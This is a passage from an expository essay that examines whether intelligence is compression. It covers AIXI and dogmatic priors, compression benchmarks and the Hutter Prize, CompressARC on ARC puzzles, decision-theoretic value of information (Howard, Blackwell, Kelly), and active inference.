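Hutter supports premise 3 by deleting twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML. Someone who only matches patterns of letters can restore a few of them, because the same phrases occur nearby. Someone who reads English can restore "two" by counting the items in a list, and an expert on markup languages can restore "attribute values". Each further kind of understanding saves more bits. Sutskever illustrates the same point with a murder mystery, in which predicting the culprit's name means working out the clues.

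Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that an ideal text compressor could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with both. Suppose the machine can compute the probability P(s) that people would write a given string s. The probability of an answer a to a question q is then P(qa)/P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer. If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, it answers just as people do.

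But people are often wrong, and an ideal compressor of their answers predicts their errors too. If 70% of them give the same wrong answer to a question and 30% give the right one, the ideal compressor uses 0.88 bits per answer and gives the wrong answer 70% of the time when asked. A model that was 99% sure of the right answer would use 4.7 bits, so it would compress worse even though it would almost always answer correctly. The ideal compressor may also have learned which answer is right, and a user might get it by asking how an expert would reply, but then the goal of answering correctly comes from the user rather than from compression.

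If premises 1 and 2 hold, compression is necessary for intelligence, because a system that cannot compress its experience cannot act well. If premises 1 and 3 hold, compression is sufficient for intelligence, but only when it is good enough. Those premises don't show that a program is more intelligent than its rival because it shrinks a file by another 1%. The identity claim is stronger than both, since it treats compression and intelligence as one ability, so that any gain in one is a gain in the other. Mahoney's heading amounts to this claim. Hutter is more cautious, and names compression and utility maximisation as two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence.

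### AIXI and the missing half

Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced in 2000, has a separate component for each concept. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a combination of Solomonoff's theory of induction with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. AIXI predicts with a mixture ξ of all the environments that a program can simulate, and gives an environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). It then chooses the action a that achieves the maximum in

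V(h) = max_a Σ ξ(o,r | h,a) × (r + V(haor))

Here h is the history so far, o and r are the next observation and reward, and haor is the history with one more round added. V(h) is the most reward the agent can expect after h.

Compression supplies ξ, but not the rewards or the instruction to maximise them. In a game from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Two players who know these chances can encode the results equally well, using an average of 1.5 bits per round. But if one always guesses one head and the other always guesses none, the first wins an average of 50 cents a round and the second wins 25.

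Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

The sum covers all computable environments μ, and V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. An environment with a 10-bit program can add at most about 0.001 to the score, and one with a 30-bit program about a billionth. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward sensible choices rather than luck. Suppose a stranger offers a woman twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and intends to shoot her if she accepts the thirteenth. After twelve free notes, accepting is still the intelligent choice, even though a less intelligent person who refused would survive. An environment where the stranger always hands over the money has a shorter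 program than one where he shoots at the thirteenth note, so it counts for more in the sum.

The universal intelligence measure uses compression only to weight the tests. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and the definition doesn't specify how the agent works internally. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), AIXI is the most intelligent agent by this measure, but nobody can apply the measure directly to real agents.

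AIXI also depends on the universal machine that defines K, much more than Solomonoff's predictor does. With a bad choice of machine, a predictor loses a fixed number of extra bits and recovers as data arrive. An agent may never recover, because its own actions determine which data it sees. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, such as never moving. Each environment gets a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The machine is chosen to give the copies much more weight than the originals, so AIXI expects almost no reward if it departs from the policy.

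Suppose that never moving earns a total reward of 0.1, that moving would really earn 1, and that the copies have 1,000 times the weight of the originals. AIXI then expects a reward of about 0.001 from moving, so it stays still. While it stays still, the originals and the copies predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift the weights between them. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike explains that AIXI abandons the policy only when it expects almost no further reward from it.

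This is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence is compression, because AIXI compresses well and still does badly. It predicts what it observes as well as an agent that knows the true environment, yet it earns a tenth of the available reward. The choice of universal machine also affects the Legg–Hutter score. Leike and Hutter show that when the measure uses a different machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

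One remedy is to make the agent explore. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. With weights of 1,000 to 1, it would eventually pick an original, move, and discover that no punishment follows. But exploration has to be added to the way the agent acts, and a better compressor would not provide it.

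### Learning from little

François Chollet proposed a different definition in 2019, which Tommy He (2026) summarises in *tufazip* as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Consider two chess programs of equal strength, one trained on ten million games and the other on a thousand. They would earn the same rewards from now on, but by Chollet's definition the second is more intelligent, provided its designers didn't build in more chess knowledge.

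Compression can partly capture how efficiently a system learns. A prequential code is shorter for a learner that finds the regularities early. But most comparisons of language models use the code length of new data under a finished model, which does not account for how much training text the model needed. A model trained on most of the internet compresses new news articles very well, but by Chollet's standard this is weak evidence of intelligence.

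### Compression and benchmark scores

If premise 3 is right, language models that compress text better should also do better on other tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tested this with 31 models that are now several generations old. It measured compression in bits per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and used the average score on 12 benchmarks as a stand-in for intelligence. Scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, and a typical model was about 3 points from the line.

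The result held across models with different designs and training data, but it depended on matching the text to the task. Compression of ordinary web pages was a much poorer predictor of mathematics scores, as was compression of code for general knowledge. The mathematics comparison excluded Alibaba's Qwen models because they had apparently been trained on some of the benchmark material.

A later test on code found a curved relationship between compression and scores instead of a straight line. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, saw no clear relationship when they repeated the original comparison with newer models that specialise in programming. They then used a wider set of tasks, including repairing and explaining code, and files from GitHub projects created after the models' training. The logarithm of the score fell steadily as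 bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956, so equal reductions in bits per character multiplied the score by about the same factor. They suggest that the earlier straight line was the end of this curve.

To get usable scores, Xuyang and colleagues had to train every model briefly on 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers. On one benchmark, a model returned 136 empty answers before this training and only one afterwards. It could already write code, but its skill at prediction was not enough to make it answer.

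Both studies used base models, which developers train mainly to predict text. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, which makes the model more useful but worse at compressing ordinary text. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence is compression, and so are the tiny updates that made Zhu and colleagues' model much more accurate. The correlations are good evidence that learning to predict text gives models a wide range of abilities. But larger models trained on more data tend to do better at both compression and other tasks, so the studies can't show how much of the link comes from compression itself.

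### Paying for smaller files

Compression contests apply the claim that intelligence is compression by ranking programs on size alone. Entrants for the Hutter Prize compress enwik9, a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, and the decompressor counts towards the total. An entrant who beats the record by x% wins x% of €500,000, if the program runs on a single processor core with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* credits Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll with a total of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024. The figure in July 2019 was 116,673,681, so the total fell by about 5% in five years, while language models went from writing passable paragraphs to solving competition mathematics.

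Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same file without the prize's limits on hardware. Its best total in March 2026 was 107,261,318 bytes. In October 2026 Tommy He, of the research company Tufa Labs, reported 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, which ranked second when he submitted it in September. His program, tufazip, is a language model with 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it works through the file. Even at one byte per parameter, the finished model would be bigger than the compressed file, but the sender doesn't have to transmit it because tufazip uses a prequential code. The package includes only a 4.33-megabyte starting model with two trained layers, which the program copies to make twelve.

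This is impressive compression, but the Hutter Prize ranking is a strange guide to intelligence. Because the rules count a model's size, gzip, with a total of 323 megabytes, would beat every Qwen3 model that Greene tested. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, and better by 0.01 bits per byte, would make up for its extra size only after compressing 800 terabytes of text. It blames this rule for the prize's lack of influence on mainstream AI and proposes scoring programs on future changes to Wikipedia, which nobody can memorise in advance.

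Another worry is that entrants may tune their programs to this one file, enwik9. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, thinks recent entries probably do, and asks whether a better score indicates more intelligence. Hutter replies that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a program to it means tuning it to human knowledge. That would be a good reply if programs were close to human understanding of the text, but at present entrants can also improve their scores by reordering articles or handling markup more cleverly.

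### Solving puzzles by compressing them

Counting all the bits makes more sense when there is little data and the learner starts from nothing. Chollet's ARC puzzles, first published with his definition of intelligence, are like this. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to move every object one cell to the right.

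Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a system that trains an untrained network of 76,000 parameters from scratch on each puzzle, using no other data. The network turns random numbers into grids. Training minimises the sum of two code lengths. One is the KL divergence between the distribution of the network's input numbers and pure noise, which measures how much information about the puzzle those numbers hold. The other is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output on the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to this sum, so the network may fill it in any way. By Occam's razor, the answer that comes from the shortest description of the known grids should be the right one.

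After 2,000 training steps, which took about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. At that rate the 400 evaluation puzzles would take about five and a half days one after another. Each method in the comparison had two guesses per puzzle:

| Method | Data it learned from | Solved (%) | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network (U-Net) | The puzzle itself | 0.75 | Public evaluation |
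| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20 | Public evaluation |
| Brute-force search for rules | None | 40 | Private evaluation |
| HRM, a small neural network | ARC puzzles | 40.3 | Public evaluation |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5 | Semi-private evaluation |

The puzzle sets differ, so the comparison is rough. CompressARC scored about 4% on the harder second version of the test, according to the ARC Prize, which gave the paper third place in its 2025 awards.

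The gap between 0.75% and 20% suggests that the method is powerful, but compression may not be the only reason. Liao and Gu tailored the network heavily to these puzzles. It treats a puzzle the same way when its colours are swapped or its grids rotated, and it has special operations for shifting patterns by one cell and extending them in a line. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, so the system benefited from human experience with ARC even though it had no pretraining.

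The description length that training minimises is also incomplete, because it leaves out the network's weights, which the program that prints the puzzle has to contain. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, whereas the largest grid, 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, takes about 3,000. If the weights were counted, listing the grids would nearly always be shorter. CompressARC therefore shows that a strong preference for simple explanations can achieve a lot with very little data, but the explanations are simple relative to a network that people built for the purpose.

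### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test without thinking. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, although its answers are as good as a person's.

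Compression handles a machine that stores every typical passage of text better than Turing's test does. Mahoney estimates that English carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, typical passages of 1,000 characters, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe. A machine that stored them all would be an extremely poor compressor, and someone who thinks that intelligence is compression can say that this is what is wrong with it. Compression contests count the size of the decompressor so that entrants can't gain by storing the text there.

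This reply doesn't work with the Legg–Hutter measure, which scores only what an agent does and so gives the table the same score as a person who gives the same answers. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't settle the matter either. If a short program could hold the same conversations, it could also print the whole table, which would then have a short description. To exclude Block's machine, a defender has to count the bits it stores, and so has to judge intelligence partly by what happens inside the machine.

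Counting stored bits leads to the opposite difficulty, because a very short program can make up for missing knowledge by searching. Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI that considers programs of up to l bits running for up to t steps. Mahoney gives its running time as proportional to t × 2^l, so for l = 1,000 no physical computer could finish the first move. If intelligence were only a matter of short descriptions, this program would be far more intelligent than any person. A sensible version of the claim needs a time limit, as epiplexity has, and the limit then matters as much as the compression.

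### Bits spent on noise

Lossless compression also uses bits on details that no intelligent reader would bother to remember. When the prize began, Ben Rudiak-Gould objected that a contestant has to save "every meaningless detail of how the information is presented" and expected such details to dominate the compressed file (Rudiak-Gould and Bowery, 2006). James Bowery, defending the contest, answered that these details in Wikipedia are less meaningless than noise in physics.

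Mahoney and Hutter add better replies to the objection about noise. If there are 1,000 equally good ways to word a sentence, recording which one the writer chose takes about 10 of the perhaps 100 bits needed for a sentence of 100 characters. Noise adds the same number of bits to every contestant's total, so it doesn't change their ranking. Apparent noise may also be information. Someone who types y for z may be using a German keyboard, so a compressor that links typing errors to the subject of an article has learned a real pattern.

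These replies work for pure noise, which nobody can predict, but not for details that are predictable and trivial. Hutter says that about a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links, markup and the like. Every saved bit counts equally, so a program that saves a million bits on links beats one that saves half a million by following the meaning of the articles.

### Whether compression can invent concepts

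In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) object that prediction and compression always rely on existing structures, such as the distinction between objects and their properties, and don't explain where those structures come from. In their view, Newton and Einstein produced new frameworks, while language models mostly recombine existing text.

The minimum description length principle answers part of this charge, because it gives a learner a reason to adopt a new concept. Suppose that defining a concept takes 200 bits and that using it saves 5 bits each time. If the concept is used more than 40 times, the description is shorter with it than without it. CompressARC provides a small example. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. When Liao and Gu examined the trained input numbers, they found a table matching colours to directions that nobody had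 put there. But they had given the network a slot for facts about directions and colours, so the concept of direction came from them.

Description length can be used to evaluate a proposed concept, but not to come up with one. Relying on it can also mean rejecting a good concept too early. After 30 uses, the concept in the example has added 200 bits to the description and saved 150, so a learner that always preferred the shorter description would drop it.

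The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to maintain that AI systems only repeat what they have read. In September *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. The result is less clear as evidence of invention, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A proof may also combine known concepts in a new way without introducing a new one.

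Whatever the answer, the agents relied on more than prediction. Thousands of them searched in parallel, and formal checking tested correctness regardless of how probable the text was. Developers also commonly train such models by rewarding answers that a program can verify, which can favour arguments that human writers would be unlikely to produce.

Kolmogorov complexity reflects almost none of this. A short program can check all possible proofs in order of length and print the first that proves a given statement. The complexity of that proof therefore exceeds the complexity of the statement by at most the length of the program, however hard the statement is to prove. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, whereas the agents needed 88 hours.

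## Why bits do not measure the value of information for a decision

Every bit saved shortens a compressed file by the same amount, but one bit of information may greatly improve a decision while the next thousand don't change it. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, made this point in 1966. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, the news of either carries the same number of bits in Shannon's theory. Howard concluded that no theory that "involves just the probabilities of outcomes without considering their consequences" can describe how much uncertainty matters to a decision maker. His paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, also shows how to put a price on information.

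### The price of knowing

Suppose someone has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world s, and receives a payoff u(a,s). Without further information, the best choice is the action with the highest expected utility, the average payoff weighted by the probabilities of the states. A signal X allows a different choice for each reading. The value of the signal is the resulting gain:

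V(X) = E[ max_a E[u(a,s) | X] ] − max_a E[u(a,s)]

It is never negative, because anyone can ignore a signal.

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to two. If the unit is a million dollars, the best bid is $1.25 million, which has a 37.5% chance of winning. Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the unknown amounts.

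| What the company learns | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $281,000 | – |
| Its own cost | $292,000 | $10,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | $562,000 | $281,000 |
| Both | $583,000 | $302,000 |

To the nearest $10,000, the rival bid has about 200 possible amounts and the cost about 100, so the rival bid carries 7.6 bits and the cost 6.6. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although it provides only one more bit. A company that knows the rival bid can decide whether to win the contract, while one that knows only its own cost can avoid bad contracts but still has to guess which bid will win. The values of knowing independent quantities also need not add up the way their bits do. Knowing both amounts is worth about $10,000 more than the two separate values combined, because the company then never takes a contract at a loss.

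An informative signal can also be worth nothing. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) has a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, a payoff of 1 for answering correctly, and independent signals that are each right 75% of the time. One signal raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 75%. A second adds 0.14 bits but no value, because if it agrees with the first, the best answer stays the same, and if it disagrees, both answers are equally likely again. A third signal adds only 0.11 bits, yet going with the majority of the three raises the chance of a correct answer to 84%.

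### More bits, less value

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, constructed an example in which one signal carries twice as many bits as another but is worth less. The repair problem below uses their numbers. Of every eight machines that arrive at a workshop, three are sound, three have a faulty pump and two have a faulty motor. A mechanic has time to replace one part, and earns a dollar only if that part was faulty. Before choosing, the mechanic can run one of two tests, each of which reads 0 or 1.

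| Condition | Machines | Test 1 reads 0 | Test 1 reads 1 | Test 2 reads 0 | Test 2 reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Faulty pump | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Faulty motor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Before any test, the condition of a machine has an entropy of 1.56 bits. If test 1 reads 0, the machine is equally likely to be sound or to have a faulty pump, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If it reads 1, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which leaves 1.5 bits. The average is 1.25 bits, so test 1 carries 0.31 bits. If test 2 reads 0, the odds are 3 to 1 that the machine is sound, which leaves 0.81 bits. If it reads 1, the pump and the motor are equally likely to be at fault, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.91 bits, so test 2 carries 0.66 bits. (The paper prints 0.415 where the correct figure is 0.81, but the slip does not affect its argument.)

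Without a test, the mechanic should always replace the pump, which earns an average of 3/8 of a dollar, or 37.5 cents, per machine. With test 1, the best rule is to replace the pump on a 0 and the motor on a 1. Each reading gives two correct repairs out of four, so the average rises to 50 cents. With test 2, a 0 leads to one correct repair out of four and a 1 leads to two, whichever part the mechanic picks. This again gives three correct repairs out of eight, so the average stays at 37.5 cents. Test 2 is therefore worth nothing to the mechanic, although it carries more than twice as many bits as test 1.

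Test 2 mostly reveals whether a machine is sound. The mechanic earns nothing on a sound machine, so the choice matters only for the five faulty ones, where test 1 points to the right part four times and test 2 only three. If the mechanic instead earned a dollar for each machine correctly sorted as sound or faulty, test 2 would be the better test. It would get seven of the eight right, while test 1 would get five, the same number the mechanic would get by calling every machine faulty.

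The number of bits a signal carries does limit its value. Pinsker's inequality implies that the value is at most the gap between the best and worst payoffs times √(I ln 2 / 2), where I is the mutual information between signal and state in bits. A signal that carries no bits therefore has no value. For test 2 the limit is 48 cents, but the actual value is zero.

### Better for every decision

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem, whatever the actions, payoffs and probabilities of the states. This is true exactly when the second signal is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone who sees only the first could produce the second by adding noise.

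One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Anyone with the better signal can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have with the worse one, so they can't do worse. For the other half, Liang considers every pattern of behaviour that a signal makes possible, where a pattern gives the probability of each action in each state. If signal Y is not a garbling of X, then Y makes possible some pattern that X does not. The patterns possible with X form a convex set, so payoffs can always be chosen so that the extra pattern has a higher expected payoff than any pattern in that set. Y is more useful in that decision problem.

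Garbling a signal, for example by adding noise, never increases the number of bits it carries, by the data processing inequality. But a signal that carries fewer bits is not always a garbling of one that carries more, even for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the two answers are equally likely. Signal A gives the correct answer 60% of the time and is blank otherwise, while signal B always gives an answer, which is right 90% of the time. A carries 0.6 bits and B carries 0.53. Someone who earns a dollar for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one should prefer B. Following B earns 90 cents on average, while following A and guessing when it is blank earns 80. But if a wrong answer costs $20 and it is possible not to answer, A is more useful. Answering only when A is not blank earns 60 cents on average, while acting on B would lose $1.10. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, because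 tossing a coin whenever A is blank gives an answer that is right only 80% of the time, and adding noise to B cannot produce answers that are certain to be right.

A also carries more bits than B whatever the odds of yes and no. Rauh and colleagues credit János Körner and Katalin Marton with showing in 1975 that even this stronger condition does not make a signal better for every decision.

Two signals can also carry the same number of bits and differ in value. Suppose two detectors distinguish fires from floods, which are equally likely. One mistakes 10% of fires for floods, and the other mistakes 10% of floods for fires. Both carry 0.76 bits. If recognising a fire is worth $2 and recognising a flood $1, the average payoff is $1.40 with the detector that misses fires and $1.45 with the other. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision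 making*, use the same figures to discuss a ranking of channels that Shannon proposed in 1958. The ranking allows changes to a channel's input as well as its output. Swapping the labels of both turns one detector into the other, so they rank as equal. This suits a telephone engineer, who can choose how to encode messages, but someone using a detector can't choose whether a fire or a flood happens. Lämmel and Shikhman prove that for channels of certain sizes, including those with two inputs and two outputs, no restriction on the payoffs makes usefulness agree with Shannon's ranking.

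No single number can replace Blackwell's ranking, because a number would rank every pair of signals and Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs unranked. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) also shows that with three or more states, two signals may have no best common garbling, in which case no single signal represents exactly what they have in common.

### Where bits and money coincide

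In one well-known case, the value of a signal equals the number of bits it carries. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, noted that engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise Shannon's rate of transmission, although radar involves no coding and the theorems that give the rate its meaning are about codes. Kelly thought this unjustified without further analysis and looked for a situation where the rate would matter even without coding.

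A gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while it is still possible to bet at even odds. Suppose that 10% of the results arrive wrong. Betting everything every time maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per game, but a single error means ruin. After 20 games the chance of having any money left is 12%. A gambler who bets a fixed fraction f of the current wealth sees it grow in the long run at a rate of

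G = 0.9 log2(1 + f) + 0.1 log2(1 − f)

doublings per game. This is highest at f = 0.8, where G is 0.53. The wire carries 0.53 bits per game, and Kelly proved that the match is exact for any number of outcomes, provided that the odds are fair.

This is because a bet works like a code. Betting 80% on one team is the same as putting 90% of the money on that team and 10% on the other, since the smaller bet cancels part of the larger. The gambler divides the money in proportion to the probabilities, and at fair odds the logarithm of the growth in wealth is the number of bits that the signal saves in describing the result. Dividing the money according to the wrong probabilities lowers the growth rate by exactly the KL divergence, in doublings per game. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the growth rate is different, but the wire still adds 0.53 doublings per game. If the bookmaker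 does take a cut, the growth that the wire adds no longer matches the number of bits in this simple way.

Kelly stressed that the logarithm appears because winnings are reinvested, so wealth multiplies from game to game and its logarithm adds up. It has nothing to do with how much the gambler likes money. If the gambler's wife allows a bet of one dollar a week and no reinvestment, the gambler should maximise expected winnings instead. For the gambler who reinvests, signal A gives 0.6 doublings per game and signal B gives 0.53, so A ranks above B, as it does in bits. For the gambler with a dollar a week, B is worth more, at 80 cents compared with 60 for A.

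### Models that predict well and plan badly

Some artificial agents learn a model of their environment and use it to compare plans. Developers usually train the model to minimise its prediction loss, measured in bits, but they want the agent to earn a high payoff. Researchers call this gap objective mismatch.

A driver can choose a long road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a short road over a bridge, which takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. The bridge is closed on 30% of days, so the short road takes 25 minutes on average and the long road is better. One model puts the chance of closure at 10%. This error adds only 0.22 bits a day to its loss on average, but the model predicts an average of 15 minutes for the short road, so the driver takes it. Another model puts the chance at 90%. Its error adds 1.49 bits a day, yet the driver correctly takes the long road.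 The decision depends only on whether the predicted probability is above 20%, and prediction loss gives that threshold no special weight.

The gap can be much wider if the model also has to predict what the driver sees. The state of the bridge accounts for at most 0.88 bits a day, while the view through the windscreen may account for millions. A model of limited size therefore reduces its loss most by predicting the clouds and the tarmac accurately. Planning can make this worse, because a planner looks for the action with the highest predicted payoff and so tends to favour actions whose payoff the model overestimates.

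The mismatch shrinks as prediction loss approaches its minimum. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model's predictions for every plan are within a small KL divergence of the truth, its estimates of the plans' payoffs can't be far off. But real models are far from that minimum, and their predictions have to be good for the plans that the agent considers, which may differ from those in the training data.

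A different response is to stop training the model on everything. Two models are value-equivalent, for a given set of plans and payoffs, if they predict the same expected payoff for every plan in the set. For the driver, a note that reads "short road 25, long road 20" is value-equivalent to a perfect simulation of the city. DeepMind applied this principle in MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games using a model trained to predict rewards, good moves and the eventual result, without having to reproduce the board or the screen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model, an internal model of an environment's states and rules, need not capture every aspect of the environment.

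But the driver's note is useless to a passenger who wants the most scenic road. Measuring the value of information therefore requires choosing the payoffs first, just as the information bottleneck requires choosing a target first.

### An agent with many goals

An agent that has to pursue almost any goal cannot discard much. This is the best reply on behalf of prediction, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned it into a theorem. They consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent observes the whole state and does not act at random. For every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best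 possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of every transition to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts. The agent's goal is either to press the left button now and then see the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or to press the right button now and then see it open more than k times. The agent can't influence the door, so it should press the button for the likelier outcome. That is the right button when k is well below 30 and the left button when k is well above 30. We can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which shrinks as n grows.

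In experiments, the recovered model became more accurate as agents learned to achieve deeper goals, and the method worked even for agents much less competent than the theorem requires. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. Agents that randomise still need a model, although the model recovered from them is less accurate. The paper also shows that competence at a smaller class of goals, choices between just two sequences, is enough.

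The theorem gives good support to the premise that sufficiently general agents need prediction to act intelligently. It also shows a limit of value equivalence, since a model can omit fewer details when the agent has a wider range of goals. But the theorem has three restrictions. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. The model can also miss rare events, even though a rare event may matter most to a decision. For a transition with a probability of one in 1,000, the margin in the example above is almost five times the probability itself. Finally, the proof shows that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, which is weaker than showing that the agent consults such a model when it plans.

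A model also does not determine what an agent will do with it. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which derives a model from behaviour and a goal, with planning, which derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from behaviour and a model. Each method needs two of the three to find the other. A program that can predict the result of every chess move well enough to win can use the same predictions to lose, by choosing the move with the lowest chance of winning instead of the highest. The winning and losing programs have the same model and would compress a record of chess games equally well. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" changes about one bit in a description of the program, but the program then plays to lose. AIXI's planner is also separate from its model, so it could use the same predictions to pursue a different goal.

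## Theories that derive action from information

AIXI needs an external reward to turn its predictions into choices. Several researchers have tried to do without a separate goal. They propose that sensible behaviour will follow if an agent raises or lowers a single informational quantity.

### The free energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposes that living things perceive, learn and act so as to keep their free energy low. Suppose an animal makes an observation o, which depends on a state of the world s that it can't observe directly. The animal has a model p, which gives probabilities to states and observations, and its current beliefs about the state form a distribution q. The free energy is

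F = D(q(s)‖p(s|o)) + log2(1/p(o))

The first term is the KL divergence between the animal's beliefs and those that Bayes' rule would give it. The second is the surprisal of the observation. Suppose there is fruit nearby half the time, and the animal smells something 80% of the time when there is fruit and 20% of the time when there is none. If it smells something now, the surprisal is 1 bit, and the chance of fruit has risen to 80%. An animal that still puts the chance at 50% has a free energy of 1.32 bits. Correcting its belief to 80% lowers this to 1 bit, the lowest value any belief can give. The animal can lower its free energy further only by acting to change what it observes next.

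*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* also writes free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL divergence of the animal's beliefs from its prior expectations, which is 0.28 bits once the animal has corrected its belief. Accuracy is lower when the observation takes more bits to encode given those beliefs, and here it takes 0.72 bits. The sum of these two bit counts is a description length, like the one CompressARC minimises for each puzzle, so perception under this principle is a form of compression.

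An animal that is choosing an action doesn't yet know what it will observe. Active inference, the theory of action that Friston and others built on the principle, therefore ranks actions by their expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives its most common form, which for an action a is

G(a) = E[log2(1/p*(o))] − I(s;o)

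Here p* is a preference distribution, which gives high probability to observations the agent prefers. The second term is the number of bits the observation is expected to reveal about the state. The agent chooses the action with the lowest G.

Suppose a mouse can either eat a crumb or sniff at a hole that is equally likely to contain a cat or be empty. Sniffing gives it 1 bit of information, and eating gives it none. The mouse chooses the action with the lower score. If its preference distribution gives the crumb a probability of 0.8 and each of the two possible smells 0.1, eating scores 0.32 bits and sniffing scores 3.32 − 1 = 2.32, so the mouse eats. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, eating scores 1.32 and sniffing 0.74, so it sniffs.

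### The dark room

A dark, silent room is highly predictable, so an animal that acts to avoid surprisal should apparently find one and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debate this objection in a 2012 dialogue. Friston replies that surprisal depends on the animal's model as well as its sensations, so an animal that expects a varied world finds a dark room surprising and leaves. Animals that live in caves have models that lead them to expect darkness.

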